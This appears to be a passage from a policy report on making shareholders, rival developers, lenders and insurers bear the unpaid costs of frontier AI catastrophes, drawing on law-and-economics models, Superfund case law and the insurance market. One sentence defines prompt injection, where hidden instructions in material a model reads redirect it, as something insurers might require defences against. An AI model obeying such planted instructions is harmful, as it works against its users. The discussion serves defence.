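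Joint and several liability gives the wealthy investor a strong reason to check the hotel's fire precautions and its insurance. But it would work badly for a listed company, because a share would carry more risk for a rich owner than for a poor one. Under the proportional rule, a share has about the same expected value for everyone, and investors can spread the risk across many companies.

The amounts owed need not ruin small investors. Hansmann and Kraakman think even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed a listed company's value by more than five times. If it did so by five times, someone who had put 5% of a $100,000 portfolio into the company would owe $25,000. Because Anthropic's valuation is high, an investor with $1,000 of its shares at the offer price would owe less than $500 if an accident left $500bn of damages unpaid.

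Amazon would owe $73.5bn of that $500bn on its 14.7% stake. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts the stake at close to 11% on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares the company may have to issue later. At 11%, Amazon would owe about $55bn, so a statute would have to specify how to measure ownership. It would also have to deal with convertible notes, of which Amazon held $6.2bn at the end of June. Hansmann and Kraakman predicted that wealthy investors would disguise shares as debt, and expected courts to treat the worst cases as shares.

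This liability would make developers more careful mainly by raising their cost of capital. If investors thought a developer reckless, they would pay less for its shares, and it would have to sell more of the company to raise the same money. Anthropic had about $900bn of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, so the price of new shares is likely to matter to it. Shareholder votes would have less effect, because the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes. The holding company's controlling shares carry no economic rights, so it would owe nothing on them under a rule based on economic ownership.

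Shareholders could also avoid liability by selling their shares when they heard of an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman compare several dates for determining which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on those who owned shares on the day of the judgment, shareholders would have years to sell to people who could not pay. If it fell on those who owned shares on the day the wrong occurred, courts would have to identify that day, which could be when the developer trained the model, when it released the model or when an attacker misused it.

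One proposal would fix shareholders' liability on the earliest of three dates: when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are highly probable, or when the company dissolves without a successor. Whoever owned the shares on that date would stay liable for the accident even after selling them, and later buyers would not be liable for it. Managers could announce the date, and courts could set an earlier one if managers waited too long. This would stop most last-minute selling, but investors who feared a catastrophe could still sell long before any accident to people who have few assets or live in countries whose courts would not enforce the debt.

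Critics of the proposal argued mainly that courts would struggle to collect from shareholders in other states and countries. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that disputes over jurisdiction could be among the most troublesome. But they argued that bankruptcy trustees already collect from thousands of debtors, and that a trustee would need to reach most shareholders, including the largest, but not all. The problem would arise with Anthropic, which offered its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe as well as America. But Amazon and Google, American companies with large assets, together hold 28.4% of its capital stock.

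A legislature could therefore start with shareholders who own more than, say, 5% of a frontier developer. This would avoid most of the collection problem, but it would encourage investors to stay just below the threshold and leave much of the shortfall unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss the related objection that liability would discourage large holdings, which give investors a reason to monitor a company.

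Another objection is that listed companies have seldom gone bankrupt because of tort claims, so the problem may be small. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the number of bankruptcies understates the problem. A company worth $3bn that causes $10bn of harm may settle for $2.5bn and survive, because its victims know they could never collect more than $3bn. Hansmann and Kraakman also cite 11 large asbestos companies that went bankrupt after 1982. One was Johns-Manville, whose trust for victims spent its $1.7bn on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

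### Making rival developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would jointly cover the rest. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman models the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the policies of an insolvent competitor.

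He expects developers to monitor each other because each would lose money from the others' accidents. They might agree on minimum safety practices and pay outside auditors to check them. They might also form a mutual insurance company, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices. Rivals could then withhold cover from a reckless developer, although that developer may not mind losing cover for accidents at other companies.

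Suppose the developer in the original example has four rivals, each also with $100bn of assets. After the developer's $100bn, the $1,000bn accident leaves $900bn unpaid, or $225bn for each rival, but each can pay only $100bn. The precaution that halves the 1% risk is therefore worth $0.5bn to each of the five companies. Together they gain $2.5bn from a precaution that costs $2bn, but no single company would pay for it. They would have to negotiate over who pays, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. A single lender with $400bn at stake would not have this problem. An accident on this scale would also bankrupt all five companies, including the careful ones.

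The incentive works better for safety tools that developers can share. Friedman notes that a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models is easy to copy and hard to profit from, so developers have too little reason to create one. Under his scheme, a developer that invented a tool halving the risk at all five companies would save $2.5bn, even if it gave the tool away.

Monitoring is harder because the companies compete. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes constantly releasing new models as necessary to stay competitive. A developer that persuaded a rival to delay a model would reduce its own liability and could also win the rival's customers. It would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the rival would suspect this and resist.

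A developer would also resist showing competitors its unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses. An independent auditor could solve part of the problem by examining every developer and telling the others only whether it met the agreed standard. The developers would then rely on the auditor's judgement and make little use of their own expertise, which is the main reason to use them as monitors.

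Competition law limits what developers could agree to do together. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably be lawful under the "rule of reason", by which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An American exemption would not bind authorities in Europe. Shared audits should be fairly easy to defend, while an agreement to postpone new models would look more like a cartel restricting output. An exemption for audits, shared tools and incident reports would therefore be safer than one that let developers coordinate release dates or prices.

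Shared liability might also make developers less careful if they expected others to pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company with valuable safety research or pass its technology to a less careful owner. A legislature could instead make rivals start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

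The formula is a more serious weakness because computing power, parameters and revenue measure a developer's size rather than its care. A developer that spent $2bn on the precaution would score the same as before, while one that shrank would pay less even if it cut its safety team. To reward care directly, the formula would need to include the results of independent safety audits. Otherwise the scheme would provide more money for victims and give developers some reason to share tools, but little reason to improve their own practices.

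## Making lenders and investors liable

Banks do not compete with the developers they lend to, so lender liability avoids the rivalry that would complicate shared liability among developers. But economists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether lender liability would make borrowers more careful. A liable lender can check its borrower's precautions, or it can charge more for the loan, which can itself lead to more accidents. The best evidence comes from American environmental law, which exposed some banks to the cost of cleaning up their borrowers' toxic waste until Congress removed most of that liability in 1996.

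### How lender liability can cause accidents

In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) modelled a firm whose owner cannot pay for a serious accident, a lender that cannot see how careful the owner is, and a potential victim. He found that making the lender liable can make accidents more frequent.

Suppose a company borrows $100m for a project that will bring in $140m, unless an accident wipes out the revenue and bankrupts the company. The chance of an accident is 10%, and the owner can cut it to 5% by spending $1.4m on precautions. Lenders compete to make the loan, so they ask for a repayment that just covers their expected costs.

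If the lender owes nothing to victims and expects the owner to take care, it asks for a repayment of $105.3m, because a 95% chance of receiving $105.3m is worth $100m. The owner keeps the other $34.7m if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. Taking care raises the owner's chance of keeping the $34.7m by five percentage points, which is worth $1.74m. That is more than care costs, so the owner takes care.

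Now suppose the law makes the lender pay $200m to the victims of an accident. Even if the owner is careful, the lender expects to pay out $10m, so it has to ask for a repayment of $115.8m. The owner would then keep only $24.2m if all went well. Care would be worth only $1.21m to the owner, who therefore stops taking it. Lenders foresee this and raise the repayment to $133.3m. The owner still expects a profit of $6m, so the project goes ahead with twice the risk of an accident.

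Liability backfires in this case because an accident bankrupts the company, so the lender can recover its expected losses only when no accident happens. The higher repayment it charges reduces the owner's profit if there is no accident but doesn't change what the owner gets if there is one. The owner then has less to lose from an accident and takes less care to avoid one.

Pitchford concluded that partial liability works better than either full liability or none. In the example, the owner takes care if the repayment is $112m or less, which the lender can afford to offer if its liability is $128m or less. Setting the liability at $120m would therefore make the project safer than setting it at $200m, though accident victims would receive less. Pitchford found that requiring the owner to invest a minimum amount could be just as efficient. If the owner put in $4m and borrowed only $96m, a lender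 liable for the full $200m would ask for a repayment of $111.6m, which is low enough for the owner to take care. To set either the liability or the minimum investment correctly, a legislature would have to know what care costs and how much it reduces the risk.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as fixed. Liability would give a lender that can choose its borrowers a reason to look for an owner rich enough to pay for an accident. This objection has some force in an industry with many possible owners, but less for frontier AI, where lenders can choose among only a few developers and none could pay for the worst accidents.

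### What changes when the lender can check

Pitchford's lender cannot see what the owner does, so it responds through the price of the loan. Suppose instead that the lender can pay $2m to verify the owner's care and make care a condition of the loan. Suppose also that care now costs $6m, far more than the owner would spend voluntarily. The lender and the owner can divide any gain by adjusting the repayment, so they will choose the arrangement that gives them the larger joint surplus.

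| Joint surplus | Care taken and verified | No care, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Lender owes victims nothing | $25m | $26m |
| Lender owes victims $200m | $15m | $6m |

With care, the project's expected revenue is $133m. Subtracting the $100m invested, the $6m for care and the $2m for verification leaves an expected surplus of $25m. Without care, expected revenue is $126m, which leaves $26m. The two parties would therefore skip the check if victims had no claim on the lender. Liability of $200m reduces the expected surplus by $10m if the owner takes care and by $20m if it does not, so the check now leaves them $9m better off. Any liability above $20m would change their decision.

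At $200m of liability, the check would be worth buying at any price up to $11m, but only if it works. If the owner could pass it without taking care, the lender would have spent $2m and would still face a 10% risk. The joint surplus would be $4m, less than the $6m without a check. Lenders would stop checking and go back to charging for the risk, which would produce the result Pitchford described.

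*Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, another theoretical paper, reaches a less favourable conclusion about lender liability. It finds that, even when monitoring is possible at a cost, making lenders liable distorts how firms finance themselves and leaves them taking too little care. Requiring firms to hold cover, either an insurance policy or a lender's guarantee, does better in that model. The distortion is plausible in practice because a firm that dislikes a liable bank's price or questions can often raise money from someone else.

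### Partial liability, bargaining power and hidden care

In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont find that the effect of making a bank fully liable depends on what it knows about the firm it lends to. A fully informed bank takes full account of the environmental risk. A bank that cannot observe the firm's profits lends too little. If the bank cannot observe the firm's care, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects, and the firm still takes too little care too often.

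Making a lender liable for all the harm from an accident can stop a worthwhile project. Suppose that care again costs $1.4m, as in the earlier example, that the lender cannot verify it, and that an accident would do $400m of harm. With care, the project is worth $11.6m to society, net of expected harm. But a lender liable for all $400m would lose money on any repayment low enough to keep the owner careful. It would also lose money on a careless owner, even if it took the whole $140m whenever the project succeeded, so it would refuse the loan. Partial liability can sometimes solve this, but Boyer and Laffont found cases where the liability needed to induce care was also too high for the bank to lend.

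Pitchford's result can reverse when the lender has bargaining power. He assumed that lenders compete until they make no profit. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, also considered a lender with all the bargaining power. He found that joint liability was then better than liability for the firm alone, and that the best amount of liability often exceeded the actual damage.

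Suppose, for example, that care costs only $0.5m and a single lender sets the terms. Without liability, the lender would demand the full $140m and earn $26m on average, leaving the owner nothing to protect. Asking for just under $130m would make the owner careful, but the lender would earn only about $23.5m. With liability of $200m, the lender earns about $13.5m from the lower repayment and $6m from the higher one, so it asks for less to make the owner careful. If care cost the original $1.4m, the lender would have to leave the owner at least $28m to get the same result, and it would rather accept the carelessness.

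Pitchford (2001) agreed in a reply that lenders' bargaining power and wealth reduce the perverse effect. Banks may not know which case applies to them. When Britain considered a similar liability, edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* reported that UK banks disagreed on whether they would raise or lower interest rates.

*The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) adds a regulator that can fine or reward the firm but may be unable to control its contracts with its backers. In this model, extending liability to the backers is useful because it discourages them from writing contracts that lead the firm to take less care. It works best if the backers have enough money to pay the fines. It adds nothing if the regulator can dictate the contracts or if the firm has most of the bargaining power.

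Pitchford's model also includes only one kind of accident, which always bankrupts the firm. Lewis and Sappington responded in a comment, also called *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (2001). According to later authors, their argument was that if a firm also has small accidents that it survives, a lender can charge it more after each one and reward it when there are none. This would encourage care that prevents large accidents too, provided the firm cannot hide small accidents from the lender and the same effort prevents both kinds.

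Neither condition fits frontier AI well. A developer could hide a failed internal test from its bank more easily than a factory could hide a chemical spill from its neighbours. The developer could also reduce its chatbot's everyday errors without making the model any harder to use in a cyberattack. Tying a loan's interest rate to the number of reported incidents might mostly encourage the developer to report fewer.

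A related problem arises when lenders can see only some of a firm's precautions. *Extended liability for environmental accidents* (Hutchinson and van 't Veld, 2005) found that in this case extended liability makes firms bear the full social cost of their activity but doesn't lead them to take the best mix of precautions. It drives some firms out of the industry, which is an improvement given how much care the firms take. But directly regulating the visible precautions works better than extended liability, and combining the two distorts firms' incentives further.

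This is a serious objection to lender liability for AI. If a bank can tell whether a developer commissioned an outside audit, a regulator probably can too, and could require the audit itself. Lender liability then makes sense only if banks would learn something the regulator would not, or would act sooner. A legislature that plans to combine lender liability with safety regulation should also not assume that it will get the full benefit of both.

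Liability may also change how a lender behaves after an accident. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?* argues that a liable bank is more willing to refinance a firm that has caused damage. The firm can then expect to survive an accident, so it invests less in preventing one. The effect might be strong for a frontier developer if its lenders were liable for its unpaid damages, because they would have an extra reason to keep it in business.

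### Superfund and the banks

The United States exposed lenders to this kind of liability through the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as CERCLA or Superfund. The act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from several groups, including the site's owners and operators. Courts have held that this liability is strict and usually joint and several, so a company that contributed little to the pollution can be made to pay for the whole clean-up. The liability has no cap, and the average clean-up cost roughly $25m to $30m in 1995.

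The Act exempted a lender that held an ownership interest mainly to protect its loan and was not "participating in the management" of the site. Congress did not define participation, so the courts had to. Schott's *Lender Liability Under CERCLA* recounts the main cases.

In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), a bank foreclosed on a closed paint factory. It boarded up windows, changed the locks, asked what it would cost to remove drums of waste, and showed the property to buyers. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that the bank was not liable, because a lender lost the exemption only if it took part in the site's day-to-day operations, not if it merely had the financial power to control waste disposal. The court declined to dismiss the claim against a second bank, Mellon, because the parties still disputed how far it had been involved in management.

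A lender could also become liable by acquiring the property. In *United States v. Maryland Bank & Trust* (1986), a bank bought a borrower's land at a foreclosure sale and still owned it a year later, when the EPA removed 237 drums of hazardous waste and 1,180 tons of contaminated soil. The court held the bank liable as the owner. It reasoned that banks could otherwise foreclose on polluted land, let the government clean it up, and sell it at a profit. The court advised lenders to investigate before lending, or to avoid buying the land at foreclosure.

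*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) went much further. Fleet had lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia that later went bankrupt, leaving 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The government alleged that Fleet had set prices for leftover stock, decided when to lay off workers, and controlled access to the plant. The Court of Appeals for the 11th Circuit said Fleet would be liable if the government proved these facts. It also said a lender could be liable even without running the borrower's facility, if its involvement in the borrower's finances gave it the "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste.

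The judges expected this standard to make lenders investigate a borrower's waste treatment, charge more if it was poor, and insist on improvements before lending again. Boyer and Laffont point out that this assumes a lender can observe what its borrower does. A different court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *Guidice v. BFG Electroplating*. It thought a high threshold for liability would encourage banks to monitor borrowers, while a low one would encourage them to call in their loans and leave.

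The disagreement arose partly because *Fleet Factors* based liability on the lender's relationship with the borrower. The court said that lenders could monitor any aspect of a borrower's business, but a lender that negotiated strong rights over waste disposal might be giving the government evidence of its capacity to influence how the borrower handled waste, so avoiding the subject would have looked safer. A rule that made every lender liable just for making the loan would not give lenders this reason to avoid it.

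Later in 1990 the Court of Appeals for the 9th Circuit took a narrower view in *In re Bergsoe Metal*. A port authority in Oregon had financed a lead recycling plant and held title to it as security. The court held that the port's rights to inspect the plant and take possession of it did not count as participation in management, because the port had not used them or otherwise managed the plant.

In 1992 the EPA tried to settle the matter with a rule that let lenders inspect and monitor borrowers, and that exempted lenders from liability if they could influence borrowers but had not done so. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1994, ruling that Congress had not given the EPA the power to decide who was liable. Congress acted in 1996, in a statute that *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996) describes as buried in a spending act of several thousand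 pages.

Under the 1996 Act, participation in management does not include "merely having the capacity to influence" a site. A lender may put environmental covenants in a loan, inspect the site, require the borrower to deal with a leak, and renegotiate the loan without losing its exemption. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or exercises control comparable to a manager's. Lenders can therefore check a borrower without becoming liable, but they lost much of their reason to check because they are exempt even if they don't. A legislature writing a rule for AI could copy the list of protected activities but not the exemption, so that a lender would owe the same amount whether or not it had checked the developer.

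### What happened when the liability ended

The 1996 Act changed more for lenders in the 11th Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia) than for lenders elsewhere. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) uses this difference to measure the effect of lender liability on pollution. Its difference-in-differences method compares how plants in the 11th Circuit changed after 1996 with how other plants changed over the same period. The data cover 3,400 plants, 250 of them in the 11th Circuit, between 1992 and 1999.

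Once their lenders were largely free of liability, plants in the 11th Circuit increased their on-site pollution by 13.7% relative to other plants. Their environmental violations rose by 17.54%, and activities that reduce pollution by changing the production process fell by 36.64%. Employment rose by 2.08%, and output did not change.

Several details suggest that lenders had been restraining the plants. Air emissions, which did not expose lenders to liability under CERCLA, stayed the same. Pollution rose more at firms with more debt or closer to bankruptcy, and for the toxic chemicals most likely to lead to an EPA clean-up. A liable lender would have had the most influence or the most to lose in these cases. On this evidence, the monitoring that the *Fleet Factors* judges hoped for had a larger effect than the higher borrowing costs that worried Pitchford.

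The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Bellon reports a 13.7% rise in pollution in the introduction but 13.2% in the detailed results. There, Bellon derives the 17.54% figure from the share of chemicals that plants released on site, and estimates that the chance of a violation rose by 2.5 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the average rate of 11.9%. Only 5.7% of plants reported such activities, so the 36.64% fall is a large change in something uncommon.

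In February 2026, the US Census Bureau released a version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* that is still a working paper. This version also finds that pollution rose, but it puts the fall in investment in pollution-reducing technology at 14.7% and reports small distortions to production and employment. It adds that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans and may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. Pitchford predicted the higher prices, but they did not have the result he feared, perhaps because lenders charged dirty firms more than clean ones. That would reward care in a way that a uniform increase does not.

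The study's design also has weaknesses. Only one circuit had the stricter standard, so another change in those three states could have produced the same pattern. Bellon tested 12 measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances and found no sign of such a change. Bellon also lacked good data on the firms' loans and had to infer what lenders were doing from what happened at the plants.

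It is also unclear how much liability lenders in the 11th Circuit thought they faced. Schott regards the "capacity to influence" passage as dicta, remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. The EPA's rule gave lenders some protection between 1992 and 1994, which falls within Bellon's "before" period. If lenders relied on the rule, the study may understate the effect of removing liability. But if they had never taken the *Fleet Factors* standard seriously, the rise in pollution when Congress abolished it would be hard to explain.

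Other research supports the view that creditors can reduce pollution when they lose money from it. In *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, Chen studied a law passed in December 2001 that protects careful buyers of contaminated land from clean-up liability under CERCLA. The law made polluted land easier to sell, so pollution reduced the value of lenders' collateral by less. Ground pollution then rose by 14% to 25% at plants whose parent companies had recently broken a loan covenant, which is when lenders have the most power. It changed little at other plants.

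But lenders can also charge polluters more without reducing pollution. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that American banks largely ignored pollution risk until regulators began to test whether the banks could survive a severe downturn. The banks then raised interest rates for polluting borrowers by about as much as they would after a one- or two-notch cut in a credit rating, yet emissions did not fall. The case differs from Superfund because these banks faced general pressure on their capital rather than liability for a particular site. Even so, a legislature should not treat a higher interest rate as evidence that a borrower has become safer.

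Akey and Appel's study of parent companies points in the same direction as Bellon's on lenders. Its estimate of 5% to 9% is smaller, even though a parent formally controls its subsidiary and usually knows more about it than a bank does. The two studies cover different legal changes, so the difference between their estimates does not show that lenders monitor better than parents. For AI, the result for parents applies most directly to Google, which owns DeepMind outright and could order it to change its safety practices. Amazon has only a non-voting minority stake in Anthropic, so it could not order such changes there, even if it owed a share of the unpaid damages.

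### From contaminated land to AI models

Lender liability would probably have a weaker effect on the largest AI developers than it had on factories, because these developers depend less on bank loans. Bellon found the strongest effects at heavily indebted firms. Anthropic, which has far more cash than bank credit, could refuse a loan that came with safety conditions. It also has the bargaining power, and Hiriart and Martimort's model suggests that liability for backers achieves little in that case.

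For the same reason, Pitchford's perverse effect would be small at such a company. It occurs when a higher repayment takes a large part of the owner's profit. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1,100bn, so a more expensive credit line would hardly change how much its shareholders stood to lose in an accident. Both effects would be stronger at a smaller developer that financed most of its computing power with debt. Its lenders might insist on better safety practices, but if they could not verify those practices, the extra interest could make the developer more reckless.

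Another difficulty is that liability for such large harms could make borrowing too expensive. The developer in the earlier example has assets of $100bn and a 1% chance of causing a $1,000bn accident. If $40bn of its funding came from loans, and its lenders had to pay all of the $900bn that it could not, their expected cost would be $9bn, or 22.5% of what they had lent. The developer would probably sell shares instead of paying that much extra to borrow.

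Suppose the law capped the lenders' liability at another $40bn. Their expected cost would be only $0.4bn, which a developer might accept. But the $2bn precaution that halves the risk would save the lenders $0.2bn and the developer $0.5bn, a total of $0.7bn, so they would not pay for it. Capped liability could still make them pay for cheaper precautions, or for a check costing a few million dollars if it led the developer to take such a precaution. A typical Superfund site cost tens of millions of dollars to clean up, which a bank could afford to pay in full.

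Lenders have more power in the deals that supply Anthropic with rented chips, because Anthropic will probably need more of these deals and lenders can set new conditions in each one. In these deals, a company borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders could require that company to include safety terms in the lease, but they have less reason to do so because Broadcom backs much of the debt.

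The collateral in these deals also gives lenders less reason to care about safety than land does. A toxic leak lowers the value of the land that secures a factory's loan, so the bank has some reason to prevent one even without legal liability. If an AI model causes a catastrophe, the chips that trained it still work, and the lender can rent them to another company. Liability would therefore have to create nearly all of the lender's interest in safety, whereas in the pollution cases it added to an existing one.

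Ordinary commercial concerns already give lenders reason to examine some of a borrower's AI practices. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), an article from the law firm Goulston & Storrs, recommends that lenders ask how a borrower trains and maintains its models and how much it depends on other companies' data and infrastructure. It suggests having borrowers confirm that they may lawfully use their training data and that they know of no misuse of their models. Borrowers might also have to report serious model failures and promise to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks".

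These terms protect the value of the loan, and most of them concern data, intellectual property, regulation and lawsuits. A developer could keep a promise of reasonable governance and still release a model that helps attackers write computer worms. According to the article, terms tailored to AI are unlikely to become a uniform market standard soon. But the reporting terms could be a useful starting point for a liability rule, because a lender that learned of a serious failure could refuse to lend more until the developer had dealt with it. The loan agreement would have to define a serious failure and specify what the lender could do about it.

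Verification is the hardest part of Superfund-style liability to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the chemicals in a factory site's soil and compare the results with a legal limit. In many Superfund cases, the contamination was already there when someone inspected the site. A lender to an AI developer would have to judge whether a model might cause harm later, when used by people the lender doesn't know. The model may also change several times during a five-year loan, so a check at signing would soon be out of date.

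Banks could hire specialists to assess developers' safety practices, as they can for analysing soil samples, and share the cost. In the numerical example, lenders with enough liability were willing to pay more than five times the basic price of a check, so cost need not be the main obstacle. The greater risk is that a developer passes the check without being safe, in which case the lender has no reason to pay for it.

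A legislature should therefore not make lender liability its main tool for large developers. Once there is a safety check that a careless developer would fail, lender liability could be useful for developers that rely heavily on debt and for lenders that finance chips. Until then, high liability would mostly make loans more expensive or push developers to raise money from shareholders instead. Modest liability would do less damage and would still give lenders a reason to demand better checks.

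## Requiring developers to insure

Insurers take on liability by contract, so a statute can't impose it on them in the way it can on lenders. If the law made insurers pay more than their policies promised, they would raise their prices sharply or stop selling to developers. A legislature that wants insurers to examine developers has to create demand for insurance by forbidding developers to operate without it, and has to specify what the policies must cover. A loosely written duty would leave catastrophes uninsured, while a strict one would require cover that nobody sells in late 2026. Even the strict version discussed below would make insurers liable for far less than a catastrophe could cost.

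### How an insurer can reduce risk

Insurance on its own weakens a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1.5bn, and can halve that chance by spending $8m. The precaution reduces expected harm by $15m, so an uninsured developer that could pay for the accident would take it. If a policy covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution and skips it. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard.

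An insurer can restore some of the incentive with a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. A $500m deductible makes the precaution worth $5m to the developer, which is too little to justify taking it, while a $900m deductible makes it worth $9m, which is enough. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is simply less insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect, because policyholders do not respond in proportion to their cover. He cites an experiment in health insurance, which may be a poor guide to how a large company behaves.

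The insurer can also base the premium on risk. If it keeps the $500m deductible and takes $10m off the premium of a developer that adopts the precaution, the developer saves $15m in total and adopts it. But the insurer then has to find out what the developer is doing. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants and adjust premiums according to the results. Car insurers track some customers' driving electronically. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to tracking became 30% safer. But careless drivers were less likely to agree, which is a reason to make inspection compulsory for AI developers.

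An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover even if it cannot work out how much the precaution should lower the premium. Many cyber insurers, for example, require companies to use more than a password to protect their accounts. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The insurer would need to know only whether the developer had these defences, not how much they reduced the risk.

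An insurer's refusal to cover a developer is normally a weak threat, since the developer can operate without insurance. Compulsory insurance would give insurers more leverage, because a developer that no insurer accepted would have to stop operating.

After an accident, an insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of its policy. That punishes the developer but may leave victims with nothing, so a statute could make the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny cover to a company's directors and officers, according to the Hindustan Times report on AI insurance. Executives might respond by fixing problems sooner, or by stopping staff from recording them.

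Insurers sometimes try to make a whole industry safer. Car insurers developed crash tests long before America's road-safety regulator did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Once an insurer has sold a policy, preventing accidents adds to its profit because it pays fewer claims. Safer customers might otherwise stop buying insurance, so insurers have more reason to prevent accidents when cover is compulsory. Competition weakens this motive, because a rival can offer lower premiums to the customers that the first insurer made safer.

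### When insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard

Trout combines these effects in a two-part framework. He first asks how far an uninsured company's care falls below the right level, whether because of limited assets or for other reasons. The larger the shortfall, the more an insurer could improve the company's care. He then asks whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that its policy creates. If they do, insurance brings the company closer to the right level of care than liability alone would, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

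He expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A company whose product injures its own customers loses sales, so it already has a reason to be careful. Studies of pollution insurance offer some support for focusing on catastrophes. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for serious accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

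People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100m also get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. When insurers enter a new market with small policies, they often do little research and learn the risks from claims. They cannot do this with catastrophes, because the first claim might ruin them, so they either stay out of the market or study what could cause an accident before one happens.

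The kind of insurer also matters. A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders, so they keep the savings when losses fall. They also know each other's business and can put pressure on a careless member. Trout notes that most well-known cases of insurers acting as private regulators involve mutuals, and that even sceptics think specialised insurers can reduce losses.

Liability insurers can also save money by helping their customers avoid paying for harm, for example by hiring good lawyers or advising a company to keep fewer records. Trout thinks strict liability would make such tactics less useful, because a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer covering every developer might then prefer to keep industry standards low, because customers that fell short of higher standards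 would be easier to sue.

Insurers also struggle when claims arrive years after the conduct that caused them, as happened with asbestos. Suppose thieves steal a model in 2027 and use it in an attack in 2030. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so a policy that lapsed in 2028 would pay nothing. An "occurrence" policy covers incidents that happened during its term, whenever the claim arrives, but the parties could dispute whether the incident was the theft or the attack. A statute that required insurance would have to settle this, and could require developers to keep their cover for some years after they withdrew a model.

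### What developers can buy in late 2026

Munich Re's limit is $50m, according to a company spokesman cited in the Hindustan Times report. That is half the size that Trout's contacts said attracts close attention. At the end of June, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments were about 2,600 times Munich Re's limit.

Anthropic described the shortage of cover in the registration statement for its share offering, which became public on October 26th 2026. It warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect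 themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and Anthropic included many. Its risk section has 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's (chart in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But its warning about insurance agrees with what specialist insurers say about the market.

Ordinary insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that much of the American industry uses. Since January 2026, its forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage to other people. The broadest form excludes any such claim "arising out of" generative AI. National Law Review warns that this phrase can exclude a loss even if AI was only one of its causes. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broader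 "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to the development of AI as well as its use.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The number appears to come from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors and searched state filings up to July 31st. But Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* says Trades Coverage found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records also covered other kinds of commercial insurance, such as umbrella policies and professional liability.

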